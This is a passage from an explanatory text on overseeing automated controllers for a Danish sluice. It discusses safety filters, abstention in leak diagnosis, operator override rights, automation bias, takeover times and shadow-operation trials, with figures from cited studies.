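A low count can be misleading too. When the flow into the column rose by 20%, product purity drifted. In some runs, the language model treated the drifted value as its new target. The plant followed that target, the purity drifted further, and the model adjusted its target again. Without the filter, this happened in six of ten runs at the worst operating point.

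The filter let the first steps through because each proposal looked stable for 30 minutes and broke none of the nine limits. It intervened only when the drift had come close to a limit. By then, the last accepted target had also drifted, so the filter held the plant at the wrong purity. This still cut the median accumulated error from 6.40 to 0.49, but none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to the proper target within the simulated hour.

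The fix had to come from outside the filter. Rosenthal added one instruction to the language model's prompt to clarify the target, and the drift disappeared in all ten runs. The study is a single-author preprint about one simulated plant, and a language model that sets targets differs from a trained gate policy. The same mechanism could still occur at a sluice, where "keep the last approved setting" might mean leaving 14 gates open.

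Intervention counts are more useful if the operator also records which limit triggered each block and whether the substitute action differed from the proposed one. The digital twin can then estimate what the blocked action would have done.

### Abstention

A controller can also *abstain*, leaving the decision to a person. Two measures of how well this works are *coverage*, the share of cases in which the controller acts, and *precision*, the share of those actions that are right.

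Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, built a system that decides whether to recommend digging for a leaking pipe. A drop in pressure can come from a leak, high demand, a faulty sensor or a valve in the wrong position. The system simulates each explanation and compares it with the sensor readings. It recommends digging only if the evidence passes six fixed checks, one of which requires the most likely zone to have a clear lead over the second. A language model reviews the evidence and can add an objection, but it can't overturn a failed check.

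On a simulated network with 550 events, the system acted on 223 and was right about 214. That is a coverage of 40.5% and a precision of 96.0%. The researchers also varied the noise in the pressure sensors:

| Sensor noise | Right zone when it had to name one for every leak | Precision when it could abstain | Coverage achievable without any mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 94.3% | 98.1% | 29.3% |
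| 0.05 m | 81.7% | 96.1% | 12.9% |
| 0.10 m | 70.7% | 91.3% | 6.9% |

Noise made forced answers much worse, but precision fell by only about seven percentage points because the system acted on fewer cases. The figures in the last column are rough because they varied widely between repetitions.

Mu and colleagues tested this cautious approach on 194 repair locations from a Chinese city's records, using simulated pressure signals. Most of the leaks were tiny. The system recommended five digs, of which three were right. A system forced to answer every time would have recommended 194 digs with a precision of 12%, finding about 23 leaks and wasting about 171 digs. That is about 20 more leaks and 169 more wasted digs, so digging everywhere would be worthwhile only if finding a leak were worth more than about eight wasted digs. That depends on the costs of a leak and of a hole in the road, which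 precision and coverage don't measure.

Better software would not have helped much. Even with a gauge at every junction and five nights of averaging, only 17 of the 194 leaks would have produced a signal strong enough to justify digging. The researchers instead added a cheaper response for weaker evidence. In 85 cases, a crew with listening equipment would have gone to the right district based on measurements of the flow into each district.

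Abstaining is harder for a gate controller than for a leak detector, whose abstention only means that nobody digs. The gates have to be in some position even when the controller abstains, and leaving 14 of them open in a rising sea risks flooding. The engineers therefore have to choose a default and decide how soon a person must respond.

They also have to limit how often the controller calls for help. The controller in the clock example has an inaccurate sea gauge, so it would call a guard 48 times a day if it abstained whenever a possible sensor error would change its action.

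### The case for operator override

Guards may know things the controller has no input for, such as how the water smells or that a diver is working near the gates. Override also gives people a way to object when the cost function leaves out their interests.

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes to extend this power beyond the control room:

| Who may intervene | On what grounds | For how long |
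|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Immediate danger | Up to 4 hours |
| City official | Measures of fairness, access or service quality pass a threshold | Up to 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Serious and lasting harm | Up to 30 days |

Each intervention switches the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested. In one simulation, a power company has to cut 76.5 MWh of supply during a shortage. Under the original controller, customers with medical or accessibility needs lose 49.7 MWh, which is 5.6 times as much as everyone else relative to demand. The fallback cuts the same total but reduces their loss to 14.2 MWh. In a traffic simulation, the median wait for pedestrians falls from 90 to 56 seconds, while cars are delayed by an average of six more seconds.

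These results show that the fallbacks can be fairer, but the data are synthetic and the original power controller puts the vulnerable group at a disadvantage by design. The results also provide little evidence about human judgement, because in the proposed procedure software compares the measurements with thresholds and applies the fallback.

Choosing a fallback would be difficult at Hvide Sande. Shutting the gates is safe for a few hours, but in the twin's simulation of January, the streams would raise the fjord by almost 8 cm during a 72-hour pause and by 77 cm during a 30-day hold. A long override therefore needs another way to run the gates, such as the baseline rules or the guards themselves.

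The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. Under the same article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

### The case against relying on operators

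Awareness may not be enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with help from a very reliable but imperfect computer. People without the computer did better than those with it, who missed events that it failed to point out and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

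Operators can also be slow to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A person that slow could not serve as the backup for a breaker that has to cut off a fault in a fraction of a second. A sluice allows more time. With 14 gates open in the January example, the fjord's level changes by about 8 mm if a guard takes an hour to respond, so the greater risk is that nobody notices the problem.

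Loss of skill is a slower problem. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to fly by hand was mostly intact, but without automation many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. By analogy, guards who seldom run the sluice might still know how to open a gate but be less sure when to open it.

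Even alert and skilled operators can make a good controller worse. Let $e$ be the share of the controller's decisions that are wrong, $d$ the share of those that the guard corrects, and $f$ the share of right decisions that the guard wrongly overrules. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

$$d\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose the controller is wrong in 10 of 1,000 decisions. A guard who corrects 80% of these errors but also overrules 5% of the good decisions removes 8 errors and adds about 50. The guard reduces the total number of errors only by overruling fewer than about 1 in 120 good decisions. Similar concerns about human reliability led the designers of the Maeslant barrier to take people out of its closing decision.

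This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a guard's mistakes cause a few needless gate changes and the controller's mistakes flood houses, frequent overrides can still be worthwhile. Designers can also restrict overrides to actions that the shield allows, which limits the harm from a wrong override if the shield's model is right.

### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the controller receives live readings and records what it would do, while people still run the gates. The hotel valve controller described at the start works this way. Mushkani recommends such trials for testing alarms and displays before a system takes control. At Hvide Sande, a trial would also be the first to compare the learned controller with the guards on the same days.

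Disagreements between the controller and the guards, like overrides in the log, can point to unwritten rules. They can also expose a faulty sensor. If the two disagree only when one gauge reads high, engineers can check that gauge.

A disagreement between the guards and the controller doesn't show which was right, because the guards' choice determines the water levels that follow and nobody observes what the controller's choice would have done. Engineers can estimate that in the twin, but the estimate depends on the twin's accuracy.

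The number of disagreements is also hard to interpret. Suppose the controller wants to open the gates at 02:00 and a guard waits until 05:00. The log then contains 18 disagreements in a row, although the two differ only on when to open the gates. Agreement can be just as misleading, because most decisions leave the gates as they are.

The trial also never exposes the controller to the results of its own actions. If the controller tends to let the fjord rise too far, the guards will keep the level down, and the trial won't show whether the controller can recover from a high level. A short trial may not include a severe storm. A three-month live test contains about 30 separate three-day periods, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of one period in ten.

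The guards should make their choices before they see the controller's recommendation. Otherwise automation bias could raise the agreement rate without making the controller any better.

Engineers can test a shield in the same way by recording how often it would have blocked the guards. Frequent blocks during ordinary, successful operation would suggest that a limit is in the wrong place or that the shield's model of the fjord is too pessimistic. Engineers could then correct the problem before the shield can keep a gate shut.
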